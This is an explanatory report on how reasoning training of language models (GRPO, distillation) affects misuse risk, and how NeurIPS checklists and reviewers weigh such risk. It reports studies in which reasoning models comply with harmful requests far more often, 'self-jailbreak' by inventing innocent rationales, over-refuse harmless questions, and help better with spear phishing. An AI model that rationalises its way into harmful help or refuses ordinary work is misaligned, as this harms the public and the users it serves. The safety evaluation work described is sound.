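# Misuse risk in research that improves language-model reasoning, and how authors and reviewers weigh it before publication

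## How reasoning training works and why its misuse is hard to judge

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before answering. Company laboratories and universities develop the training methods and publish many of them as research papers. A method that makes a model better at mathematics may also make it better at helping with fraud, hacking or weapons. Authors, reviewers and editors have to judge, usually with little evidence, whether a paper adds to that danger and whether anything done at publication would reduce it.

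The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses a riddle to show what the intermediate steps do. The riddle describes something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning answered "sugar cube" at once, then gave a strained justification. A reasoning model tested a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against the riddle's lines and settled on coffee. Writing out these steps, which researchers call a chain of thought, takes extra computing power each time someone uses the model and helps most in mathematics, coding and science.

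Misuse is already a practical concern. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists finding exploitable software flaws among defenders' uses for downloadable models, and attackers can use the same skill. Z.AI, the Chinese developer that co-wrote the framework, let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 first because of the model's potential for misuse, and published it only after safety evaluations.

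### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

Developers first pre-train a language model on an enormous body of text, which produces a base model with broad knowledge. Post-training then shapes what the model does with that knowledge. Reasoning training is a kind of post-training. It mostly uses reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a computer can check, or distillation, and many projects use both.

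In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, a scorer rates them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. For ordinary chatbots, the scorer is usually a second model trained on human preferences. *Tulu 3* (Lambert et al., 2024) replaced that model with a function that verifies the answer, and named the result reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The check can be crude. When the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model, a mathematics answer earned 1 if it matched the reference answer and 0 if it did not (DeepSeek-AI, 2025, supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*). Programs had to pass hidden tests. The company left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine.

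DeepSeek's algorithm, group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), goes back to Shao and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*. The standard method before it, PPO, needed an extra model, typically about as large as the one in training, to predict how well an answer would score. GRPO drops the extra model. The model in training answers the same question several times, and the algorithm compares each answer with the rest of the group. The result of the comparison is the answer's advantage:

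$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$ and $G$ is the number of answers.

Take four answers to one question, of which only the first is right, so that the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0. The mean is 0.25. The squared distance from the mean is 0.5625 for the right answer and 0.0625 for each wrong one. These average 0.1875, and the square root of that, the standard deviation, is 0.433. The right answer therefore has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, about 1.73, and each wrong answer has −0.25 / 0.433, about −0.58. (Software that divides by three instead of four when it averages the squares gets 1.5 and −0.5, which changes nothing important.)

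Training then adjusts the model so that every word of the right answer becomes a little more likely and every word of the wrong ones a little less, in proportion to the advantages. Steps that didn't help reach the right answer get the same credit as the steps that did. To keep training stable, a cap removes any gain from changing an answer's probability by more than a set proportion in one round, and a penalty grows as the model drifts from a reference copy.

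If rewards are only 1 or 0 and a share $p$ of the answers is right, a right answer has an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and a wrong one has $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. Rare successes therefore have a large advantage. One right answer in sixteen, the group size in one of DeepSeek's smaller experiments, would have an advantage of about 3.87. If all the answers are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question, a weakness that *RePO* (2025) sets out to reduce. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who reviewed the DeepSeek paper for *Nature*, makes the same point in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, saying that fifteen wrong guesses give no signal, so the base model has to be a decent guesser from the start. This also limits misuse, because anyone who wants to train a model directly on a harmful task needs a base model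 that sometimes succeeds at it and an automatic way to recognise the success.

### Why researchers call these methods generic

The calculation above uses only the share of answers that passed, whether the subject is algebra or anything else. Shao and colleagues divide a training method into the data source, the reward function, and the algorithm that uses both to change the model. Only the data and the reward depend on the subject. *MedLoc-R1* (2026) applies the same advantage formula to medical images. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists formal logic, factual questions and games, along with mathematics and code, as areas where verifiable rewards work. This is why the method is called "generic", a word that also matters in the ethics rules of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

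The tasks do have to be checkable, though. A computer can test whether an attack on a program works, so hacking is close to what the method does best. It cannot so easily grade a fraudulent letter, and a laboratory procedure has to be tested in a laboratory. For tasks like these, the worry is transfer, where practice on checkable subjects also improves reasoning elsewhere. Shao and colleagues trained on about 144,000 questions related to two mathematics collections and saw gains on all the benchmarks they reported, including Chinese ones, but those were still tests of mathematics. DeepSeek trained R1 on science directly, using questions that included 22,000 multiple-choice science items, nearly half of them in chemistry and almost a third in biology.

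Researchers also disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only brings out old ones, a dispute that Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026) survey in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*. Some found that a base model, given enough tries at each problem, catches up with the same model after reasoning training. Others found that the trained model produced solutions the base model never did. Later work suggests that these findings can be partly reconciled, because reinforcement learning extends what a model can do provided that earlier training has supplied the component skills.

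How much reasoning training adds to misuse risk depends partly on whether the ability was already in the base model. If it was, the training mainly saves a misuser repeated attempts, which take little effort when the misuser can check the answers. A model that is right the first time is much more useful when the misuser cannot tell its good answers from its bad ones.

### Distillation

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. DeepSeek-AI collected about 800,000 sample answers, three quarters of them in mathematics and code, and trained smaller open models to imitate them, without reinforcement learning. The student with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition. A model of the same size trained instead with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement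 learning scored 47.0%.

Distillation may not need even 800,000 examples, since Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers have managed with 1,000. They add that distillation cannot advance the state of the art by itself, because it requires a teacher model already at that level, but that it can spread abilities quickly, even from closed models. A collection of worked answers therefore deserves as much attention from a reviewer as an algorithm does.

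### What a paper can release

A paper on reasoning can make five things public: an idea, code, data, a reward environment and trained weights (the numbers that make up the model). Each saves a misuser a different kind of work.

Publishing the idea behind a method saves others some of the search for what works. DeepSeek-AI describes its failures as well as its successes, including an attempt to score each step of the reasoning, a tree search borrowed from game-playing programs, and early runs on smaller models that brought no meaningful gain. A reader with bad intentions can use this information too, but still has to find engineers, hardware and a base model. Publishing the code also saves much of the engineering, including the work of choosing settings that are easy to get wrong. When DeepSeek compared two training algorithms, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with one setting at its common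 default of 0.95, and almost as well once the team changed it to 1.0.

How much work a dataset saves its user depends on what it contains. Someone with only questions and an answer key still has to do the whole training run, whereas worked answers from a strong model are most of what distillation needs.

The reward environment is the software that sets tasks and marks attempts. It is nearly trivial to build for arithmetic. For programming, DeepSeek lacked the official tests for about 7,600 competition problems, so it had a model write candidate tests and then filtered them using solutions already known to be right or wrong. A comparable environment for breaking into computers might be the part a misuser lacks, so a paper that provides one could be sensitive even if its algorithm is unremarkable.

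Anyone who downloads a reasoning model's weights avoids nearly all the work and expense of training it, and nobody can recall the weights after release. DeepSeek-AI puts R1's training at 147,000 hours of chip time, or $294,000 at $2 an hour, on top of the cost of the base model. Downloaders don't need to be skilled either, because, as Tse and colleagues point out, a professional team can remove a model's refusals once and re-release it for ordinary users to run. The largest models still take substantial hardware to run and alter, which limits part of the risk to well-funded groups.

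This ordering is a judgement with little measurement behind it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) urges funders to support work on which components of AI systems contribute most to real-world risk. Meanwhile, authors can publish some parts of their work and withhold others. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), a study of how people manipulate AI search engines, reports its measurements but withholds the content templates and tools that would make manipulation easier.

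### Dual use, uplift, marginal risk and safeguards

A dual-use technology can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (2026) notes that the term has broadened over time, and it now often covers any technology with a good purpose and a harmful use its makers did not intend. By that definition nearly every reasoning method is dual-use, so the label is of little help in judging a method's risk.

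Uplift is how much a tool raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task. Researchers measure it by comparing people who have a model with people who have, for example, only the internet. Marginal risk is the risk a publication adds beyond what is already possible without it. In a hypothetical example, 10 novices in 100 complete a harmful task with a search engine, 14 with a model that anyone can already download, and 15 with a new model. The new model's uplift over the search engine is five percentage points, but releasing it adds only one, because people could already use the downloadable model.

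Authors often rely on this distinction. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* defends publication partly by arguing that a commercial market in manipulation already exists. This argument is good when somebody has measured the baseline, but Tse and colleagues report that most evaluations don't do this systematically. They also warn that small additions can compound over successive releases that each looked acceptable alone.

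Safeguards are the refusals trained into a model, and the filters and access limits placed around it. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons. Filters and access limits work only while the developer runs the service. Once the weights are public, only the trained refusals remain, and a few steps of further training can often remove them.

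When a paper releases only a method, there is no model to safeguard. *Probe Before You Edit* (2026), a paper on AI agents for drug design, includes an author checklist with the answer "No" to a question on safeguards for risky releases. An accompanying note says that an appendix discusses dual-use risks but that the paper documents no specific safeguards for releasing the method.

Judging the misuse risk of a paper on reasoning training means guessing what other people would do with it, including which data, reward and base model they would choose. *Malicious Repurposing of Open Science Artefacts by Using Large Language Models* (2026) used language models to turn benign published work into harmful proposals in a range of fields, but concluded that people still have to assess how severe and how feasible the misuse would be.

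### The path to publication

Machine-learning research often appears first as a preprint, a manuscript that the authors post on a public server. The server's moderators check that it is research and belongs in its category, but they do not normally weigh its risks. Only co-authors or an employer have a formal chance to object before it is posted.

The authors also submit the paper to a conference or journal. Large conferences may require a checklist on matters such as societal impact and safeguards, and the organisers can reject a submission that breaks the rules without sending it to reviewers. Otherwise, several researchers from the field review the paper. They can ask for more experiments, a fuller impact statement or a different release plan. They can also raise an ethics flag, a formal request for specialists to examine the paper's ethical issues. These specialists may recommend changes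 but usually do not decide on acceptance. An area chair, a senior researcher responsible for a batch of papers, weighs the reviews and the authors' replies and recommends a decision. The programme chairs make the final decision and may accept a paper on condition that the authors change something. At a journal, an editor makes the final decision and can send a manuscript back for several rounds of revision, which gives referees more leverage than they have in a conference discussion lasting a few weeks.

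Referees can influence only what is not yet public. DeepSeek released R1's weights in January 2025 and *Nature* published the paper on 17 September, so the referees' requests could change the article but not the model that people had been downloading for months.

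## Models compared before and after reasoning training

Researchers can replace some of this guesswork with experiments that send the same harmful requests to a chat model and a reasoning model built from it, then compare the answers. The reasoning model may refuse less often and may give better help when it complies.

Changes in refusals and changes in the quality of help matter to different misusers. Refusals stop chatbot users who give up when the model declines a request. They do little against someone who has downloaded the weights and can train the refusals away, so only the quality of the help matters for that person. Most of the experiments below measure refusals, which are much easier to measure than the quality of help.

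### Refusals after training on worked answers

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared Qwen-32B-instruct, a chat model from Alibaba, with three reasoning models that other groups had built on it. They sent each model 1,000 harmful questions from a public collection called BeaverTails, and a separate moderation model judged the answers to give a "harmful score", the percentage that were harmful. The chat model scored 16.7 and the reasoning model s1.1-32B scored 60.4, which is 3.6 times as high. The paper prints this rise of 43.7 percentage points as 43.7%.

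The table also gives each model's accuracy on GPQA, a set of doctoral-level multiple-choice questions, and the harmful score after two kinds of repair.

| Model | GPQA accuracy (%) | Harmful score | After training on short refusals | After training on reasoned refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-instruct | 40.4 | 16.7 | – | – |
| s1.1-32B | 58.6 | 60.4 | 0.8 | 30.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 55.6 | 50.7 | 6.3 | 42.1 |
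| LIMO-32B | 49.5 | 29.5 | 1.2 | 30.5 |

All three reasoning models learned by imitating worked answers. Training s1.1 took only about 1,000 of these answers, compared with about 800,000 for DeepSeek's distilled models, yet s1.1 lost more of its refusals. The amount of training therefore doesn't explain the loss by itself. Huang and colleagues found that models with higher accuracy also had higher harmful scores. Three models are too few to establish that better reasoning causes the loss, especially as they also differ in their training data.

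The increase in harmful answers from s1.1 also appears with a different judge. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested s1.1-32B and the chat model it was trained from on 1,000 BeaverTails prompts, and scored the answers with a classifier from another project, HarmBench. The chat model gave harmful answers to 9.9% of the prompts and s1.1-32B to 50.3%. This judge was more lenient than the earlier one, but the gap was again about 40 points. On four smaller sets of requests, the increase was between 13 and 35 points. OpenThinker-32B, which was also trained on worked answers, gave harmful answers to 27.5% of the BeaverTails prompts but did no worse than the chat model on requests for hate speech.

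Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, found even larger changes across several model families. They used StrongReject, a set of 313 plainly harmful requests, and had a language model rate each answer from 1 (completely safe) to 5. They set the threshold for failure at 2, so failures include fairly mild lapses. The original models failed on fewer than 5% of the requests, and the reasoning versions failed on 60% to 95%.

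The researchers also examined the cases in which models helped with harmful requests. In 20% to 60% of these failures, depending on the model, the model's reasoning supplied an innocent explanation that the user had never offered. In more than 85% of the cases with such an explanation, the reasoning had also correctly described the request as harmful or illegal. When asked only to label the prompts safe or unsafe, the models were right 95% to 99% of the time. Training on mathematics and code had made the models less inclined to refuse harmful requests, though they could still recognise such requests.

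### Reinforcement learning may do less damage

Cho and colleagues also tested six models trained with verifiable rewards in mathematics or code. After this training, the share of harmful answers fell by an average of 3.2 percentage points. It rose by 24.8 percentage points for the two models trained to imitate worked answers.

Their theory of why this should happen starts from the penalty that keeps a model near its starting point. Suppose that the model can answer a question along several lines of reasoning. Each line $r$ has a chance $g(r)$ of earning the reward and a chance $s(r)$ of being safe. If training reaches its optimum, it multiplies the original probability of each line by a weight, $w(r) = e^{g(r)/\beta}$, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Here $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. The average safety of the answers then changes by

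$$\Delta = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(s, w)}{\operatorname{E}[w]},$$

where the covariance and the average use the original probabilities.

For example, suppose a model is equally likely to give a safe answer or an unsafe one. If both earn the reward equally often, their weights are equal and the chance of a safe answer stays at 50%. If the safe answer succeeds 20% of the time and the unsafe one 80%, then with $\beta = 1$ the weights are about 1.22 and 2.23, and the chance of a safe answer falls to about 35%. Cho and colleagues argue that success at mathematics is unrelated to safety, so the covariance is zero and training preserves refusals.

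This account of when refusals might survive is useful but limited, because the formula treats each question separately, whereas a real model uses the same weights for algebra and for a request to help with a crime. In practice, developers calculate the reward and the penalty only on the training questions. If learning algebra also changes how the model answers harmful requests, neither the reward nor the penalty corrects the change. The penalty was also very weak in the group's runs, with $\beta$ at 0.0001 for the smaller models and 0.001 for the largest. At those values, training to the optimum would almost completely remove the safe line in the example.

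The argument therefore depends on the experiments, and their average hides differences between models. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B already gave harmful answers to 62.6% of the BeaverTails prompts. It had few refusals to lose, and its safety scores improved after training, which lowered the average harm. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct is a better test because it refused most requests at the start. Its harmful answers on BeaverTails rose from 9.9% to 15.7%, with standard errors of about one point each, while its results on the four smaller sets hardly changed. This rise is small compared with that of s1.1, which started from the same model and reached 50.3%. But the reinforcement learning runs stopped early and improved reasoning only modestly, so safety may have declined less simply because the training changed the model less.

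Yong and Bach's results suggest the opposite. The models that failed in their tests include UniReason, which was trained by reinforcement learning on about 47,000 mathematics problems, and Nvidia's Nemotron, which they also describe as trained only by reinforcement learning. The two papers name different reinforcement-learned models and use different judges, so the disagreement is unresolved.

*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared matched chat models with reasoning models trained by fine-tuning on reasoning traces, distillation or reinforcement learning. The most striking result was for the distilled models, whose safety score on a set of adversarial prompts fell from 80% to 20%. The average toxicity score was 17.7% for the chat models, 31.4% after reinforcement learning and 41.9% after fine-tuning on reasoning traces. Toxic language is a poor proxy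 for help with a weapon, but the order agrees with Cho and colleagues' view that reinforcement learning is the gentler method.

In the same audit, the models fine-tuned on reasoning traces refused 82.7% of harmless questions about whether an action was wrong, against 0.5% for the chat models. The training had made the models more likely to refuse some harmless questions as well as more likely to answer harmful ones.

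### Is reasoning to blame, or fine-tuning?

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the new data are unrelated to reasoning or harm. Qi and colleagues found this in ordinary chat models, in earlier work that Yong and Bach cite. The usual explanation is that training on new data overwrites some of what the model learned about refusing, because the new data contain no examples of refusal.

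In one test, *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares how three kinds of harmless training data affect a small model distilled from R1, whose final answers already complied with 44% of harmful requests. The researchers trained the model further on everyday instructions, school mathematics or medical questions, then measured an internal signal that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. At the end of the user's request, the signal was as strong as before in every case. At the point where the model starts to reason, it kept 60% to 70% of its strength after training on everyday instructions, 80% to 89% after mathematics and almost all of it after medical questions.

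In this model, training on ordinary instructions did more damage than training on mathematics. The measure is indirect, because the model almost stopped reasoning after training on ordinary instructions, so the researchers could not cleanly compare refusals.

Another way to isolate the effect of reasoning is to switch it on and off without changing the model's weights. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this with Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. They asked the model to play a teacher who was incompetent, offensive, lazy or willing to grant improper requests from students. Nine human experts voted on whether each of 100 answers was harmful. The share judged harmful was 0.68 with reasoning off and 0.89 with it on.

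Of the 21 additional harmful answers, seven came from the incompetent and lazy teachers. A model that plays a lazy teacher convincingly is following instructions well, and hardly anyone would call this misuse. The rest came from improper requests, where the count rose from none to 14 out of 25. That is closer to misuse, but the test was small, with five prompts each combined with five student messages. Both modes also use the same weights, so the experiment measures the effect of writing out the reasoning, which may differ from the effect of training a model to do it.

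In larger tests, the direction of the effect varies. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) switched reasoning on and off in four open models, using 2,500 harmful and 2,885 harmless prompts. The models made the same decision either way on 70% to 97% of the prompts. When reasoning changed the decision, three models complied more often and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b refused more often. No model improved at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

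Ri and colleagues could also predict the final decision from the model's internal state at the first word of its reasoning, with a balanced accuracy of 76% to 88%. This seems to conflict with Yong and Bach's account, in which rationalising during the reasoning leads a model to help. Yong and Bach tested for causation by regenerating the rationalising sentences in 102 cases, and the internal shift towards compliance disappeared. But they chose cases in which the failure had already occurred, while Ri and colleagues sampled prompts at random and found that about 74% of the apparent changes of mind came after the outcome was practically fixed. Both may be right if rationalising matters in a minority of answers. In most answers, the model's earlier training on refusal seems to matter more than the reasoning it writes.

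### Restoring refusals

Adding refusals to reasoning datasets should help if the main problem is that the datasets contain none. Yong and Bach retrained a smaller version of s1.1 on its usual 1,000 science problems plus 50 safety examples. Each example contained reasoning about a request based on written usage policies, followed by an answer. The new model refused more than 95% of harmful requests on the safety tests and kept its accuracy in science and mathematics. About 37% of its safe responses still contained the rationalising sentences, but the model refused anyway.

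This is good evidence that reasoning about safety rules can improve refusals, an idea that OpenAI researchers developed in 2024 and called deliberative alignment. It also supports the view that the original loss came from what the training data left out. Someone who publishes a reasoning dataset could include a few dozen such examples with almost no extra work.

Huang and colleagues found a much larger loss of accuracy, which they called the "safety tax", when they followed reasoning training with safety training on 1,000 examples. Training on short refusals lowered s1.1's harmful score to 0.8, but its average accuracy on three reasoning tests fell from 63.4% to 32.5%, below the 40.8% of the chat model it was trained from. Training on refusals with long reasoning lowered accuracy by only 7 points, but it left the harmful score at 30.8 and did not make LIMO safer.

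The form of the examples probably explains much of this. The short refusals all followed the same brief line of thought, so they may have taught the model to stop reasoning in general. *ThinkSafe* (2026) supports this explanation. When the study removed the reasoning from its refusal examples but kept it for harmless questions, the average accuracy of the small model Qwen3-4B fell from 77.2% to 57.8%, and the model gave more harmful answers.

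Other methods make models safer with a much smaller loss of reasoning ability. The method in *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026) cut the rate of harmful answers to nearly 0% on two standard tests while lowering mathematics accuracy by less than 3%. *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (2026) changes the structure of the reasoning. Most of the models it changed gave far fewer harmful answers and did at least as well as before on mathematics and coding.

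Reinforcement learning can also teach refusals directly. *Self-ReSET* (2026) describes a reward of 1 when an answer is safe and does not refuse unnecessarily, and 0 otherwise. This reward has the same form as the reward for a correct sum, although a safety classifier is less reliable than an answer key. An algorithm general enough to improve hacking can therefore also improve refusals.

A model that gives few harmful answers can still have become less useful. Ri and colleagues tested several existing defences and found that many of them reduced harmful answers by making the models refuse harmless requests as well. Anyone who reports that safety training did little to reduce a model's usefulness should report how often it gives harmful answers, how often it refuses harmless requests, and how accurate it is in mathematics.

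These repairs address the accidental loss of refusal behavior. They help a developer who wants a safe model and would otherwise have released one that no longer refused harmful requests. Someone who uses a paper to train a model for fraud can leave the safety examples out.

### Better help for those who get it

*The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models refused harmful requests and how useful their harmful answers were. It compared DeepSeek's R1 with V3, the company's chat model. It also compared R1-70b, which DeepSeek distilled from R1, with Llama 3.3, the Meta model on which R1-70b was built. The study also included o3-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI. The table gives the percentage of responses that OpenAI's GPT-4o judged safe.

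| Model | General policy violations | Help with cyberattacks | Misuse of code execution | Spear phishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 52.9 | 27.1 | 70.4 | 4.0 |
| R1-70b | 46.0 | 22.3 | 43.2 | 0.0 |
| V3 | 38.8 | 14.6 | 82.2 | 0.0 |
| R1 | 51.6 | 7.4 | 49.6 | 0.0 |
| o3-mini | 70.1 | 80.9 | 95.4 | 95.0 |

The distilled model was less safe than Llama on all four tests, consistent with the other results on imitation. R1 was safer than V3 on general policy violations but less safe on the two computer-security tests where they differed. This comparison is weaker evidence about the effect of reasoning training, because DeepSeek gave R1 further training in helpfulness and harmlessness after the reasoning stage. o3-mini was by far the safest, so a model can reason well and still refuse often. OpenAI does not disclose enough about its safeguards to show how much of o3-mini's safety came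 from its training.

R1 looks worse on HarmBench's own collection of harmful requests, with a different safety classifier as the judge. R1 gave harmful answers to 30.0% of 200 requests and V3 to 18.0%. The gap was widest for chemical and biological weapons and drugs, where R1 gave harmful answers to 13 of only 28 requests (46.4%) and V3 to 1 (3.6%). For cybercrime, the rates were 42.5% for R1 and 35.0% for V3. The choice of requests and judge can therefore change which of the two models looks safer, so any single figure for how much less safe R1 is warrants caution.

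Zhou and colleagues used two automatic scorers to rate how helpful the answers were to policy questions that both models in a pair had answered unsafely. The reasoning models' answers got higher ratings and were usually more detailed and better organised. But the scorers predict what a reader would find helpful and don't test whether instructions would work, so a confident, well-organised answer with a fatal error could score well.

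The phishing test separates the two effects more clearly. Spear phishing is fraud aimed at a particular person, and the models talked with a simulated victim in 200 scenarios. V3 and R1 both attempted the fraud in every conversation, so refusals cannot explain the difference in their results. Another language model graded their skill from 0 to 5. R1 averaged 2.89 and V3 averaged 2.17. Most of the gap came from persuasion, where R1 scored 3.78 and V3 scored 2.58. The gap between R1-70b and Llama 3.3 was smaller, with averages of 1.96 and 1.61.

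This is some evidence that reasoning training transfers to persuasion, since persuasion has no answer key and DeepSeek's reasoning training concentrated on subjects that have one. R1's later general training may also have contributed. The test was artificial, however. A language model played the victim, and the grader was Llama 3.3, one of the models being compared. Nobody measured whether a real person would have sent money or given up a password.

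### From a harmful score to real harm

A harmful score gives every harmful answer the same weight, whether it is a swear word or working instructions for a serious crime. For example, one of the questions that Huang and colleagues present as harmful asks what "the f word" is in Spanish. After several hundred words of reasoning, s1.1 gave the correct word, which most people who speak both languages would know, and the moderation model labelled the answer as hate speech and offensive language.

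Despite the example, the rise from 16.7 to 60.4 shows that s1.1 complied much more often, because the same judge scored both models on the same questions and other judges found a similar gap. But it doesn't show how many of the additional answers would have helped a criminal, or how many a search engine would have matched. Estimating the danger requires knowing how often the model complies, how much each answer helps beyond what the person already had, and how serious the harm would be. These studies measure compliance quite well and have begun to measure how much the answers help.

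None of these comparisons measures uplift, because none had people attempt a task. The few human experts served as judges. This limitation matters most in biology, where the HarmBench gap between R1 and V3 was largest and success depends on laboratory work that a text classifier cannot assess.

A trial to isolate the effect of reasoning training would need at least three groups of participants: one with only the internet, one with the original chat model, and one with the reasoning model built from it. The researchers would first have to remove refusals from both models, as OpenAI did in its worst-case tests of gpt-oss. Otherwise, a lower refusal rate in the reasoning model would be mistaken for greater ability to help. The difference between the last two groups' results would be the uplift from reasoning training. For serious harms, the task would have to be a safe substitute, such as a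 harmless laboratory procedure that needs similar skills or an attack on a computer network built for the trial.

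## The NeurIPS rule on generic algorithms

Authors almost never have results from a trial like this when they submit a paper, so conferences ask them to describe possible harms in words. NeurIPS has done so since 2020. Its current instructions say authors need not mention that a generic algorithm for training neural networks might also speed up harmful projects, an exemption that could cover much of reasoning research.

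### How NeurIPS came to ask about harm

The idea predates the requirement. In *It's Time to Do Something*, first published as a blog post in 2018, Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues (2021) complained that computing researchers advertised the benefits of their work and ignored the harms. They wanted peer reviewers to make authors discuss both, starting with any relevant harm that had received significant press coverage. They would still allow publication of a paper likely to do more harm than good, but they thought a researcher who kept choosing such projects should find it harder to get a job or a promotion.

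The group expected authors to object that nobody can foresee every use of a technology. It replied that authors already make predictions when they claim benefits, and that they should put the same effort into predicting harms. The group also expected some authors to paste in boilerplate, but thought even that would be better than saying nothing.

Hecht and colleagues thought that researchers who improve storage and graphics processors should discuss privacy, because cheap storage and fast processors had encouraged companies to collect everything they could about their users. Few technologies are more general than these, so by the same standard, someone who publishes a better training algorithm, including one for reasoning, should discuss what people might train with it.

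NeurIPS required a broader impact statement for its 2020 conference. Authors had to cover good and bad consequences, although those working on very theoretical topics could write that the discussion did not apply (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021, *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*). Reviewers checked the statement, but a weak one was not enough to get a paper rejected.

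The organisers also reserved the right to reject papers on ethical grounds, regardless of scientific quality, in a clause quoted in the online post *The recent NeurIPS call for papers requires authors to include a statement*. Michael Littman, the conference's communications chair, explained in VentureBeat's *NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal impact and financial conflicts* that the ordinary reviewers would judge only technical merit. A flagged paper would also need approval from reviewers who knew both ethics and machine learning.

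The programme chairs recruited 22 of these ethics reviewers and sent them 13 papers with strong technical reviews, about one in 700 of the year's submissions. The chairs rejected four of the 13 and accepted seven on conditions; the other two presumably went through unchanged. According to *The Ethics Board* (2021), a blog post that quotes the chairs' account, some authors had to rewrite the impact statement to discuss risks and mitigations more clearly, and others had to change the work itself, for instance by removing a problematic dataset. The chairs gave no example of a condition that restricted an algorithm. The blogger could not tell what criteria the chairs used for the four rejections, and worried that reviewers would turn down papers because they disliked the research questions.

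Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022) write in *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* that NeurIPS could not reject a paper solely on ethical grounds until 2021. The call for papers and the four rejections seem to contradict that.

The compulsory statement lasted one year. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021) report in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* that authors had asked the organisers for more guidance and more freedom over where to discuss these matters. The 2021 programme chairs replaced the statement with a checklist at the end of each paper, covering reproducibility and research ethics as well as societal impact. Authors could answer "no" to some questions without risking rejection. They could discuss harms anywhere in the paper, but the discussion now counted towards the page limit, which the chairs raised from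 eight pages to nine. A paragraph on misuse therefore took up space that could have gone to experiments. Liu and colleagues found a discussion of societal impact in only 32.9% of that year's published papers.

### What the 2026 documents require

The checklist is still in force, and the organisers reject any paper without it before review. In question 10 of this year's paper template, NeurIPS (2026) asks whether the paper discusses both positive and negative societal impacts. Authors answer "Yes", "No" or "N/A" and add a sentence or two of justification. "N/A" means the work has no societal impact, and authors who answer "No" or "N/A" should explain why.

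The exemption is in the guidelines beneath the question. The organisers expect many papers to be foundational research with no particular application, but want authors to point out "a direct path to any negative applications". For example, they consider it "legitimate" to point out that better generative models could produce deepfakes (convincing fake images or recordings of real people) for disinformation. But authors need not point out that "a generic algorithm for optimizing neural networks" could help people train deepfake models faster.

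Both halves of this rule are weaker than they may look. The organisers offer the example to illustrate something that authors should do, but "legitimate" only means that they may do it. Authors may also still mention the harm when doing so is "not needed".

The wording used to be stricter. In its checklist guidelines, NeurIPS (2022) used the same two examples but added that foundational research can still have societal impacts, and it told authors to point out a direct path to harm "even if it's not specific to your work". The 2026 version omits both passages. Authors who identified harms also had to discuss mitigations in 2022, but now they are told they "could". The phrase about specificity matters most for reasoning research, because the route from a training method to a fraudster's model is rarely specific to one paper.

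A second official version of question 10, on the NeurIPS website, is looser still. This April it began "If appropriate for the scope and focus of your paper" and asked only about negative impacts. An author who reads the web page may conclude that a paper on algorithms can skip the question, but the template requires authors who skip it to explain why.

Authors must say in Question 11 whether the paper describes the safeguards they put in place for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse. The template's examples are pre-trained language models, image generators and scraped datasets. Suitable safeguards include usage guidelines, access restrictions and safety filters. The organisers concede that effective safeguards are difficult to provide and that many papers don't need them, but they ask authors to make a good-faith effort.

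A code of ethics, which NeurIPS first published in 2023, underlies the checklist. In the current version, found in the main-track handbook, NeurIPS (2026) tells researchers to consider any foreseeable way people could use their technology to injure or kill, including by misuse. Researchers should also disclose whether their approach could help with fraud, harassment or impersonation. If an application could create security vulnerabilities, they should recommend or build protections. High-risk models need safeguards that control their use, such as a code of conduct that users must accept. The conference refuses research whose main aim is to make weapons more lethal.

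The code makes no exception for generic algorithms, and a note to reviewers elsewhere in the handbook seems to contradict the exemption. The note gives two examples of ethics concerns clear enough that the reviewer doesn't need to consult a specialist. One is a paper on making autonomous weapons more lethal, and the other is a paper that "fails to discuss dual-use implications for their method". Reviewers may ask for a revision or recommend rejection, at their discretion. A paper on a new training algorithm could therefore follow the checklist exactly, leave out any mention of misuse, and still give a reviewer grounds for complaint.

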